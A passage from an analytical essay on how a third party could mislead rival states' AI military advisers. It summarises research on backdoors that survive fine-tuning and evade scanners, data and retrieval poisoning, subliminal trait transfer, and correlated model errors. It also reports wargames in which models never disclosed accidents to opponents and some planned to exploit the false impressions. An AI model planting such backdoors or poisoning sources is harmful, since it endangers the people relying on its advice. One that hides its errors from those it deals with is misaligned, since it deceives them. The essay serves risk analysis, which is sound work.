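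An adviser with a similar fault might add a false account of B's intentions to a briefing on something else, and the reader would have no suspicious figure to check. However, false posts made up 1.76% of the training text in this experiment, and C could not plant enough text to approach that share of the whole web. It might reach that share in a small fine-tuning collection, but a military would normally assemble its own, and C would have to gain access to both militaries' collections.

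### What descendants of a poisoned model inherit

C could avoid breaking into either military by planting a backdoor in an open model that both later fine-tune. It might have someone inside the company that trains the model, or publish an attractive modified version of its own. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that such backdoors can be hard to remove. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that the models they built produced harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and that this behaviour persisted through safety training. A short round of military fine-tuning, like ChatBIT's, would be even less likely to remove a backdoor, since it would not be designed to do so.

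Distillation is a much less reliable route. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* that existing backdoors mostly did not pass from teacher to student. If none of the prompts given to the teacher contains the trigger, the student's training data has no examples of the behaviour. The researchers then designed backdoors that did pass to students, and demonstrated them in four model families.

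A student may also end up with a different backdoor from its teacher's. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, gave teacher models a backdoor that made them refuse any request containing a meaningless two-letter string. They distilled each teacher into a smaller student model using 3,000 questions, 150 of which contained the string. Among Qwen models trained with the string in random positions, the teachers refused 96% of the time when they saw it. The students refused only 16% of the time, no more often than they did for other meaningless strings. When the string always came at the end, the students refused 95% of the time.

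The researchers also trained students on the same questions without a teacher, using answers written by people for all but the 150 poisoned questions, which were paired with the refusal. Llama and Gemma students learned to refuse when the string came at the end of a request almost as well as students with a teacher did. In those families, the poisoned examples explain the result more than anything inherited from a teacher. Gemma teachers reacted to the string anywhere in a request, but their students reacted only when it came at the end. An input that set off one of two related advisers might therefore have no effect on the other.

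To pass a simple backdoor from an American model to a Chinese one through distillation, C would have had to poison the American model and get the trigger into the questions the Chinese company asked that model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits pass from a teacher model to a student model even when the training material appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and several other papers describe, they gave a teacher a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers also came to prefer owls. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this works as long as teacher and student share a base model, the pretrained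 model from which both started.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose teacher and student began with the same weights and the teacher's have since moved by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of numbers that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. On any question, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If a small training step of size ε moves the student's outputs towards the teacher's in the standard way, it changes the student's weights by εJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own change is

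Δ · (εJᵀJΔ) = ε‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Whatever the questions are about, imitation moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction or leaves them where they are. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the guarantee disappears.

Later experiments show that a shared base model helps greatly but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small student models on number sequences from teacher models that favoured a particular animal. They compared each student's probability of naming that animal with the highest probability reached by any student of an unbiased teacher.

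| Relation between teacher and student | Share of students above that level | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model family | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger Qwen and OLMo models when the student models trained only on numbers.

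Preferences hidden in ordinary prose pass between model families more easily. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 answer everyday questions briefly while instructed to feel positive about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained models from Google and other companies on the rest. When asked for favourites, a trained Qwen model named Reagan in 96% of its answers, a Llama model in 74% and a later Gemma model in 6%. Models trained on clean answers never named him. Neither having a second model rewrite every answer nor filtering with exact knowledge of how the attack worked reliably removed the preference.

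In this experiment, the share of poisoned material mattered more than the number of examples, unlike in the study of 250 documents. The main training sets consisted entirely of poisoned answers, whereas a company that distils a rival's model usually mixes that model's answers with other data. A fondness for Reagan is also much vaguer than a belief that a certain troop movement means war. The experiment makes it plausible that two advisers from different families could pick up the same political leaning from a common teacher, but C would have to control that teacher's instructions or training to cause this.

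Such a leaning could last for several generations of models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three chains of models that passed on a preference for owls, with each model trained on numbers its predecessor generated. The first models mentioned owls in every test answer, their immediate students in 55.6% and the tenth generation in 21.1%. Every generation began as a fresh copy of the same base model, which is the most favourable condition for transfer. When the researchers removed the model's usual standing instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, although its internal activity still showed the preference. A military that wrote its own standing instructions might likewise suppress an inherited trait without knowing it was there.

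### Poisoned documents and the Pravda network

An attacker who poisons a document store does not have to wait for anyone to train a model. In one test in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025), the success rate of such an attack rose from 16% to 90% as the attacker put more effort into tailoring the false document to the search system. With the paper's proposed defences, the rate stayed at or below 6%. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) found that established attacks did much worse in realistic systems, which cut documents into short passages and rank the search results a second time. An attack redesigned for those systems did considerably better.

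Some of these tests assume conditions that would not hold in a crisis. *RAGuard* (2026) presents a defence against passages containing false facts, but assumes that the store also contains the correct document. In the first hours of a crisis, there may not yet be a report explaining that B's troops are on an exercise.

A and B are unlikely to keep their classified documents in the same store, so a third party would have to break into each store separately. Both advisers do draw on the open web, where the closest thing to a real attempt at large-scale poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports that about 150 sites published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly repeating material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few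 people read the sites, one of which had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 of the Pravda network's false stories and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda site to support a falsehood.

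They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that called a claim disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Their own study was small, and they collected all the answers on one day in April 2025. An informal retest by the University of Technology Sydney (2025) also gave little support to NewsGuard's figure. ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both false claims it tested, though by then the companies had had several months to react to the publicity.

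Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the citations to "data voids", subjects on which there is little reliable information. Nearly all the Pravda links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers regard this as evidence against successful manipulation, but it would not reassure A or B much. C could fill a void on purpose, and at the start of a crisis there is little reliable information on exactly the subject officials are asking about. About a third of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim presented the claim as one of several conflicting reports. In a military briefing, a report that B was preparing an attack might be enough to raise the alert level even if other reports contradicted it.

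Almost all the citations came from Copilot, so how an adviser searches the web may matter more here than which model it was built from. Two advisers built on closely related models might not find the same false page if their search systems differed. Some developers have also begun to exclude the network from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data leaves out the network's domains, along with others under European Union sanctions.

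### Guessing the crisis in advance

Anyone who poisons training data can't control when militaries start or stop using the resulting model. A developer must collect the text, train a model on it and release the model, and a military must then choose, adapt and approve it. By the time a crisis comes, both sides may have switched to other models. The Chinese military has largely stopped using Llama and the Pentagon has largely stopped using Claude, so poison aimed at either model would now mostly be wasted.

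C also has to guess what the crisis will be about and what officials will ask. A broad leaning, such as distrust of B, would affect the answers to almost any question, but such leanings appear to be weak after fine-tuning and would show up in many answers before the crisis. A backdoor for one particular situation is stronger and easier to hide, but useless if that situation never arises.

As *SilentCall* notes, Price and colleagues showed in 2024 that a backdoor can respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test before its release and start to misbehave only once it saw later news. This would help C with the timing, but C would still have to decide in advance what the model should get wrong. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the attacker could change what the planted command did at any time. The closest equivalent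 in an adviser would be excessive trust in a source that C controlled, but none of these experiments planted such trust.

C could also plant many falsehoods and hope that one proved useful. If each had an independent chance q of mattering in the next crisis, the chance that at least one of n would matter is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If C planted 100 falsehoods and each had a 1% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one would matter is 63%. But if each also had a 1% chance of being traced to C, the chance of exposure would also be 63%. A falsehood that mattered would still have to reach both advisers, survive their fine-tuning and change what they told their users.

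Retrieval removes most of this guesswork, because C can write the false page after the crisis begins, using words that officials are likely to search for. But this method does not depend on the advisers' shared lineage. Of the ways to mislead both advisers, poisoning a common ancestor exploits that lineage most but requires C to guess furthest ahead.

### Finding and removing the poison

Detection has improved, mainly for simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. But a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still pass all 13 about a quarter of the time. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context, which are the ones C would want. The paper also reports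 that specialised training has removed backdoors from some models without anyone knowing the trigger, although ordinary safety training does not do so reliably.

Attackers who know about a scanner may also be able to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines a model's weights without running the model. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but in none of 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

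None of this helps much against a false belief or a general leaning, which has no trigger to find. Draganov and colleagues sometimes detected their planted preferences by questioning the finished model, but less often when the preference appeared only after a password. Checks on a model's factual answers can also miss the damage. Tian and Rizoiu found that some poisoned models still gave the correct capital when asked directly but chose the false one more often in the game.

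Poisoning an open model is risky for C because anyone can download it and look for the backdoor, including people with no connection to A or B. If someone found the backdoor and reported it publicly, both governments would learn at the same time that their advisers were compromised, and they would have reason to suspect that a third party had been trying to mislead them.

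## When a shared error would alarm both sides

Material that misleads both advisers may alarm only one government. Suppose C circulates a forged satellite picture of A's missile launchers leaving their base. B's adviser reports that A is preparing to attack, and B's leaders may have no quick way to check. A's adviser may make the same mistake, but A's commanders know the launchers have not moved, so only B is alarmed.

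This problem affects any falsehood about what one of the rivals is doing, because that rival knows its own actions. A shared error can even help A. If A's adviser reports a deployment that A never ordered, A's officials learn that something is wrong and can guess what B may be reading. They would not have had that warning if the picture had misled only B's adviser.

To alarm both sides, a shared error must lead A's adviser to blame B wrongly and B's adviser to blame A wrongly. If both advisers conclude that B has attacked a ship, A is alarmed, but B knows that it attacked nothing. The error C needs might be called mirrored, since the advisers reach opposite answers by the same faulty reasoning. C might produce one by using an event that neither side caused, a pair of false reports, or the advisers' own tendency to see real moves as hostile.

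### An event that neither side caused

Suppose one of A's early-warning satellites and one of B's stop transmitting within an hour of each other during a crisis. C may have disabled them, or both may have failed in a solar storm. Each government knows that it did nothing to the other's satellite, but it cannot be sure what the other did. If both advisers treat an unexplained loss in a crisis as a probable attack, each will accuse the other side, and neither government can disprove the accusation from what it knows about its own forces.

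Each government still knows that it did not attack the other, so if B accuses A, A has some reason to think that its own accusation against B is wrong too. But B may prefer to hide the loss of its satellite, and if B announces the loss, A may not believe it.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, examined how models respond to each other's accidents. In 21 simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Whenever a leader chose a nuclear move, even a warning, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with a more aggressive one. Only the leader who had made the move learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the games, and Payne reports that opponents took them for deliberate aggression. No model told its opponent that a move had been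 unintended, although the instructions suggested considering it.

The models had good reason to assume intent, since at least 85% of the nuclear moves were deliberate and the opponent had made the move they saw. An adviser that saw a satellite fail would not know whether the opponent had done anything. Payne illustrates the pattern with quotations and does not count how often it occurred. The quotations come from GPT-5.2 and Gemini, which different companies developed, so two advisers may not need a common lineage to blame each other for an accident. C would also have to disable the satellites or wait for them to fail by chance. Leaders without AI might accuse each other just as quickly.

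### Two false reports

C could instead send A a false report about B and B a false report about A, much as Sheikh is said to have tried by telephone in 2008. If the advisers share a weakness, C can use the same trick in both reports. C still has to deliver them separately, because a government that saw both would know that the one about itself was false.

One of Payne's scenarios suggests what might happen if both reports succeeded. The program gave each leader a warning that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, perhaps within hours, and that whichever side struck first would probably survive. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of its game against GPT-5.2. In that game, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, but an accident turned it into an all-out attack. In earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 had de-escalated after the same alarm. Claude,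 playing against Gemini, noted significant gaps in the intelligence it had received and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini then de-escalated too, though Claude later escalated gradually and won.

On this evidence, the danger of a pair of false alarms depends heavily on which models receive them, but Payne ran only a handful of such games. The scenario also assumed that C had already succeeded at its hardest task, since it presented the warning as credible and stated that whoever struck first would survive. In Schelling's terms, this made p high and F much smaller than S. The games therefore show how models may act once they believe two such reports, but not how often they would believe them.

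### A shared habit of suspicion

C would not need a false report if both advisers tended to interpret ordinary military moves as preparations for an attack. This tendency would alarm both sides, because each adviser would misread the other state's moves in the same way. C could stage a small real incident and rely on the advisers to exaggerate it.

Payne's three models did not all share this habit. He scored their options on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and asked each model to predict its opponent's next move. On average, Gemini's predictions were 55 points too aggressive, GPT-5.2's were 43 points too mild, and Claude's were only 6 points too aggressive. Two rival states using advisers descended from Gemini might therefore both be warned of more aggression than was coming, while two using advisers descended from GPT-5.2 might both be warned of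 too little.

The games in which a model played itself partly fit this. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. When Claude played itself, in a different scenario, the first nuclear strike came on the fourth turn and the game ended on the seventh. Each model played itself only once, so the difference could come from the scenarios or the models. All three models did share a disposition not to give ground, and never chose any of the eight options for doing so, even when they were losing.

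A wargame's design may affect escalation as much as the model does. Stanford HAI (2024) described an earlier game in which all five models escalated in hard-to-predict patterns. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same but found much more restraint. Their AI players led two nuclear states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the two states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after Red received tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers gave Red an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms.

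League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives rather than the models' dispositions. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list as Payne's did, so they could not tell which difference mattered. If they are right, the instructions that A and B give their advisers matter more than the advisers' lineage. Two unrelated models told to secure victory could escalate more than two copies of one model told to keep the peace.

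Models also differ in the advice they give on the same crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on how far a state should go in 76 escalation scenarios. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time, and all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Even if A and B ran the same model, their advisers would often disagree.

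The answers also depended on which state was asking. Averaged over the models, the nuclear share was 31% for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, and India's was among the lowest. If India and Pakistan consulted the same model, Pakistan might get the bolder advice. As Jensen and colleagues note, the difference may partly reflect real policy, because Pakistan threatens to use nuclear weapons early.

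A model's opinions of particular countries can also keep a shared error from being mirrored. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models pairs of legal scenarios that differed only in which of two countries was the aggressor and which the victim. All seven treated real rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine, less evenly than fictional countries or countries with no recent conflict, by 0.5 to 2.1 points on a 15-point scale. If both advisers inherit a distrust of B, A's adviser will accuse B too readily, but B's adviser will be no quicker to accuse A.

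Two related advisers may also give different advice because they work in different languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power on its final move against a country that could not retaliate. When the nuclear power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose to launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language tested, even though they came from American, French and Chinese companies. The test presented the choice as a game in which launching guaranteed victory, so the figures probably exaggerate how often a real adviser would recommend launching.

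### When correlated errors raise the risk of war

Whether a shared weakness makes war more likely depends on how much more dangerous it is to deceive two sides than one. Let pA and pB be the chances that C's material fools A's adviser and B's adviser, and let J be the chance that it fools both. Let w1 be the chance of war if it fools only one adviser, and w2 the chance if it fools both. Suppose for simplicity that w1 is the same whichever adviser it is, and that nothing happens if the material fools neither. The chance of fooling exactly one adviser is pA + pB − 2J, so the risk of war is

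w1(pA + pB − 2J) + w2J = w1(pA + pB) + J(w2 − 2w1).

If the advisers' errors become more correlated while pA and pB stay the same, J rises, but the risk of war rises only if w2 is more than twice w1. More correlation makes C more likely to fool both advisers but also more likely to fool neither, so it does not always help C.

As an illustration, suppose pA and pB are both 0.1. If the errors are independent, J is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If they have a correlation of r, J is 0.01 + 0.09r, which is 0.064 when r is 0.6.

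| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| C fools both advisers | 0.01 | 0.064 |
| C fools exactly one | 0.18 | 0.072 |
| C fools neither | 0.81 | 0.864 |
| Risk of war if w1 = 0.01 and w2 = 0.10 | 0.0028 | 0.0071 |
| Risk of war if w1 = 0.06 and w2 = 0.10 | 0.0118 | 0.0107 |

When w1 is 0.01, a calm government can nearly always talk a frightened one out of war, and the correlation makes war about two and a half times as likely. When w1 is 0.06, deceiving one side is more than half as dangerous as deceiving both, and the correlation lowers the risk of war by about a tenth.

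If fooling one adviser is more dangerous than fooling the other, a shared weakness helps C only when w2 exceeds the sum of the two separate chances of war. The forged picture of A's launchers does not meet this condition. Fooling only A's adviser does no harm, and fooling both may be less dangerous than fooling only B's, because A then gets a warning. With that kind of material, a shared weakness works against C. With a mirrored error, such as each adviser blaming the other's government for dead satellites, w2 could be many times w1.

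### How often models make the same mistakes

Most measurements of correlated error come from exams. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

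This agreement was higher when both models came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. In the second set, sharing an architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong, even if different companies had made them. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A government may therefore not know how closely its AI adviser resembles its rival's.

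Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are ones that any model is likely to choose. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this when comparing 38 models on ten tests. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than such answers would explain, and 1 means perfect agreement. The pairs of models with the most similar writing averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. But it would not matter to C whether two advisers erred together because they were related or because the evidence was confusing. On questions about Colombian law, models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

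Studies differ on how much more likely models are to share errors when they come from the same family. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared which questions 17 image-interpreting models got right or wrong, and found a correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strongly correlated errors in the rough numerical estimates of 15 small models, but no clear difference between related and unrelated pairs.

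*Hidden Clones* gives correlations of the kind the formula needs, 0.53 for models from different families and 0.67 for models from the same family. With the same invented values as before (0.1 for pA and pB, 0.01 for w1 and 0.10 for w2), the risk of war is 0.0028 if errors are independent, 0.0066 at a correlation of 0.53 and 0.0076 at 0.67. On these assumptions, most of the extra risk comes from what all the models have in common, and a shared family raises the risk by only about another 15%. Rivals who avoided each other's models would therefore remove only a small part of the risk.

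In a crisis, officials want something closer to a forecast than to an exam answer. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The method inflates the correlation because it subtracts the same outcome from every model's forecast. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance that the event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this result is more useful to C. If the models did the same when asked whether the other side would attack, each side's adviser would overestimate the chance of an attack by the other. Spiro did not test that question separately.

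Asking the same model again, or asking another company's model, may not expose a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a small number of science questions on which GPT-4.1 and Claude models consistently gave the same wrong answer when asked repeatedly. But most of the examination studies count identical wrong answers, and an identical wrong answer to a question such as who disabled a satellite alarms only one side. No published study appears to measure how often two models advising opposite sides make mirrored errors.

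### Choosing material that fools both

These averages come from questions that nobody chose for their effect on a pair of models, whereas C would choose its material carefully. If a random piece of material fools both advisers 1% of the time, as in the example with independent errors, C would have to test about 100 pieces to find one that works on both. With a correlation of 0.6, it would have to test about 16. That difference is small if C can rehearse on close copies of the advisers.

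The search also raises pA and pB, which correlation alone does not. Suppose the chosen material has a 50% chance of fooling each real adviser and, with the same correlation of 0.6, a 40% chance of fooling both. The risk of war is then 0.042 if w1 is 0.01 and 0.052 if w1 is 0.06. Both are about five or six times as high as without the search, and it now hardly matters whether w2 is more than twice w1.

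A common lineage may therefore help C more by giving it a public ancestor to practise on than by making the advisers' everyday errors coincide. This practice is useful only to the extent that the copies C uses resemble the real advisers, and the transfer experiments showed how much success rates can drop when they differ.

### Deceiving one side may be enough

C may need to fool only one adviser. If a false report frightens B into mobilising, A will see real troops and missiles moving, and each side's fear can then increase the other's, as in Schelling's loop. Let s be the chance that B's reaction alarms A as much as a false report would have. If war is very unlikely while A stays calm, the chance of war when only B is fooled (w1) is roughly s × w2, where w2 is the chance when both are fooled. So w2 is more than twice w1 only when s is below one half. Correlated errors therefore help C only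 if alarm on one side would usually fail to spread to the other.

In 2008 the alarm did not spread, and Pakistan's subsided once India's foreign minister denied making the call. Models might spread an alarm more readily. In Payne's games, the players made 285 explicit conditional threats, and after 73% of them the opponent maintained or raised its level of aggression. But the rules awarded territory to whichever side escalated further, so the players had a reason to match each other that real governments may not have.

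If alarm would spread from one rival to the other, C does better to provoke only one, which takes less work and leaves only one trail of evidence. Provoking both is worth the extra work mainly when the rivals are good at calming each other down, because if both are alarmed, neither is calm enough to reassure the other.

### Predicting the other side's misreading

A common lineage may also help the rivals. If A has the model from which B's adviser descends, A can show its own copy the evidence that B is likely to see. Before a large exercise, A might find that the model mistakes the exercise for an invasion, and could then announce the exercise in advance or change the part that causes the error. During a crisis, A could test a forged picture of its launchers on the model and warn B that the picture is forged before B reacts.

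Armed forces already use models to imitate their rivals. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which an AI system played Russia against people from NATO countries, following a set of weights meant to reflect Russian priorities and limits on escalation. Imitating Russia's leaders this way involves much guesswork, but imitating an AI adviser should involve less if A has the same model.

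The copy would still be an imperfect guide, because a model often gives different answers to the same question. A would not know B's standing instructions or secret documents, and even B's choice of language could change the answers. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude to reason in Japanese, Claude's launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. A would need to run its copy many times, under many assumptions, and would get a range of possible misreadings.

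Assuming that the other side's adviser thinks like one's own is also risky. In a game that GPT-5.2 lost, Claude went further than it had announced, and GPT-5.2 put this down to poor self-control. Payne interprets it as a deliberate strategy that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, failed to recognise.

A correct prediction could make a crisis worse. If A foresees that B's adviser will report an imminent attack, A has reason to reassure B but also to expect B to strike first, which raises p in Schelling's comparison. The prediction makes A safer only if A tells B about the error and B believes it. A's adviser might not recommend telling B. Payne's models never disclosed an accident to an opponent, and some produced plans to exploit the false impression it had created.

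## From an adviser's error to a leader's decision

When an adviser misreads C's material, it produces a mistaken assessment. The assessment becomes dangerous only if people pass it up to a leader who acts on it before anyone finds the error. In most armed forces, several people read an assessment before it reaches a leader, and each has a chance to catch the mistake.

| Stage | Check | How the check can fail |
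|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Opens the original picture, message or document | Has thousands of items and reads only the adviser's summary |
| Written report | Gives sources and the degree of certainty | AI drafts fluent text that leaves out the doubts |
| Command staff | Compares the report with other sources | Finds the same claim in a second report that copied the first |
| Commander or minister | Asks how the analysts reached the finding | Assumes that the staff has already asked |
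| Political leader | Seeks a second opinion or contacts the rival | Has little time, or was expecting an attack anyway |

These checks protect a leader much less if each reader trusts the one before. Suppose four people read a false report in turn, and each would miss the error 20% of the time. If all four check it independently, the report gets past them about once in 625 attempts. If the last three instead half the time accept the previous reader's approval without checking, each of them misses the error 60% of the time, and the report gets through about once in 23 attempts.

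### The Chinese ship, spring 2026

A false reading got most of the way through such a chain in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story published on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military. The report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to intercept it.

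An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot a question, using intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The report's familiar format apparently made it look like any other intelligence product.

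Of the four people familiar with the episode who spoke to CNN, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the report only just before the operation, when they discovered that AI had helped to write it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. They called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

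The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with finding the error. The CNN passage that Slashdot reprints credits officials who were examining the analyst's work. In CNN's version, people further along the chain caught the mistake that the person using the chatbot had missed.

The last check worked, though very late. Officials found the fault once they went back to the intelligence behind the report, which was still available. The earlier checks seem to have failed in the way the arithmetic above suggests. The second use of AI made the finding look already examined, so later readers had less reason to examine it themselves.

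It is harder to judge how close the two countries came to war. "Almost started a war" is the opinion of one anonymous source. If the Americans had boarded the ship, they could have opened the cargo and seen that the report was wrong. China's leaders would then have had to decide how to respond to an unjustified boarding, and they had many options short of fighting. The danger would have been much greater if sailors had died before anyone opened a container.

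CNN's account involves no third party, and the chatbot seems to have misread genuine material. The error was also on one side only, since nothing suggests that a Chinese adviser misread the same cargo. The boarding would therefore have been closer to inadvertent escalation than to catalytic escalation. The case supports only the fifth step of the argument, by showing that a false reading given to one analyst can lead to an armed operation against a nuclear power. A false reading caused by C could presumably have the same effect, but C would first have had to get its material in front of that analyst's chatbot.

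### What officials did afterwards

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, had no immediate comment either. Officials do not appear to have confirmed, denied or corrected the story since, so it still rests on CNN's four sources.

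Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported that they also wanted to know whether there had been other serious failures that the public had not heard about. The senators described the ship report as a potential hallucination, meaning a falsehood that a model invents. They relied on press reports, and the material they released did not independently establish what had happened.

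Their letter cited a second case, with a much worse outcome. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The senators referred to reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. Investigators found more ordinary failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An intelligence analyst had noted that the building was a school, but others missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information with one another.

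The two accounts assign different amounts of blame to AI, but either way, someone had the right answer and their note did not reach the people choosing targets. Similarly, if an analyst in A recognised C's forgery, A would be safe only if the analyst's warning reached A's leaders before they acted on the false report.

American forces are giving more people access to such tools. A strategy announced in January 2026 aims to give all civilian and military personnel leading AI models at every level of classification. In a July letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) listed OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the companies the Pentagon had chosen to supply its classified networks. Oversight has grown more slowly. Citing a government audit, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible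 use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

CNN also found that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. Without a common standard, some offices will check very little, which helps C. But the variety of systems makes it harder for C to know which one will process its material, and an office with a different model may notice that something is wrong.

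### How far people defer to a machine

The ship's analyst is a single case, so experiments give a better idea of how readily people accept a machine's advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on a security question. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with help from either a human analyst or an AI.

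People's reactions depended on how much they already knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and whether the instructions described the adviser as highly competent also mattered. If officers behave the same way, a short training course could leave them trusting an AI adviser more than either beginners or experts would. But the participants were members of the public, with no commander to answer to and no other sources to consult.

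Holbrook and colleagues ran a harsher test of deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants looked at images, decided whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard an AI agent's opinion. The agent disagreed at random, so its disagreements carried no information. People still reversed their judgement in most cases when the agent disagreed, and became substantially less accurate as a result. The images were hard to interpret and the killing was simulated, so participants may have changed their minds more readily than an officer would over a real target.

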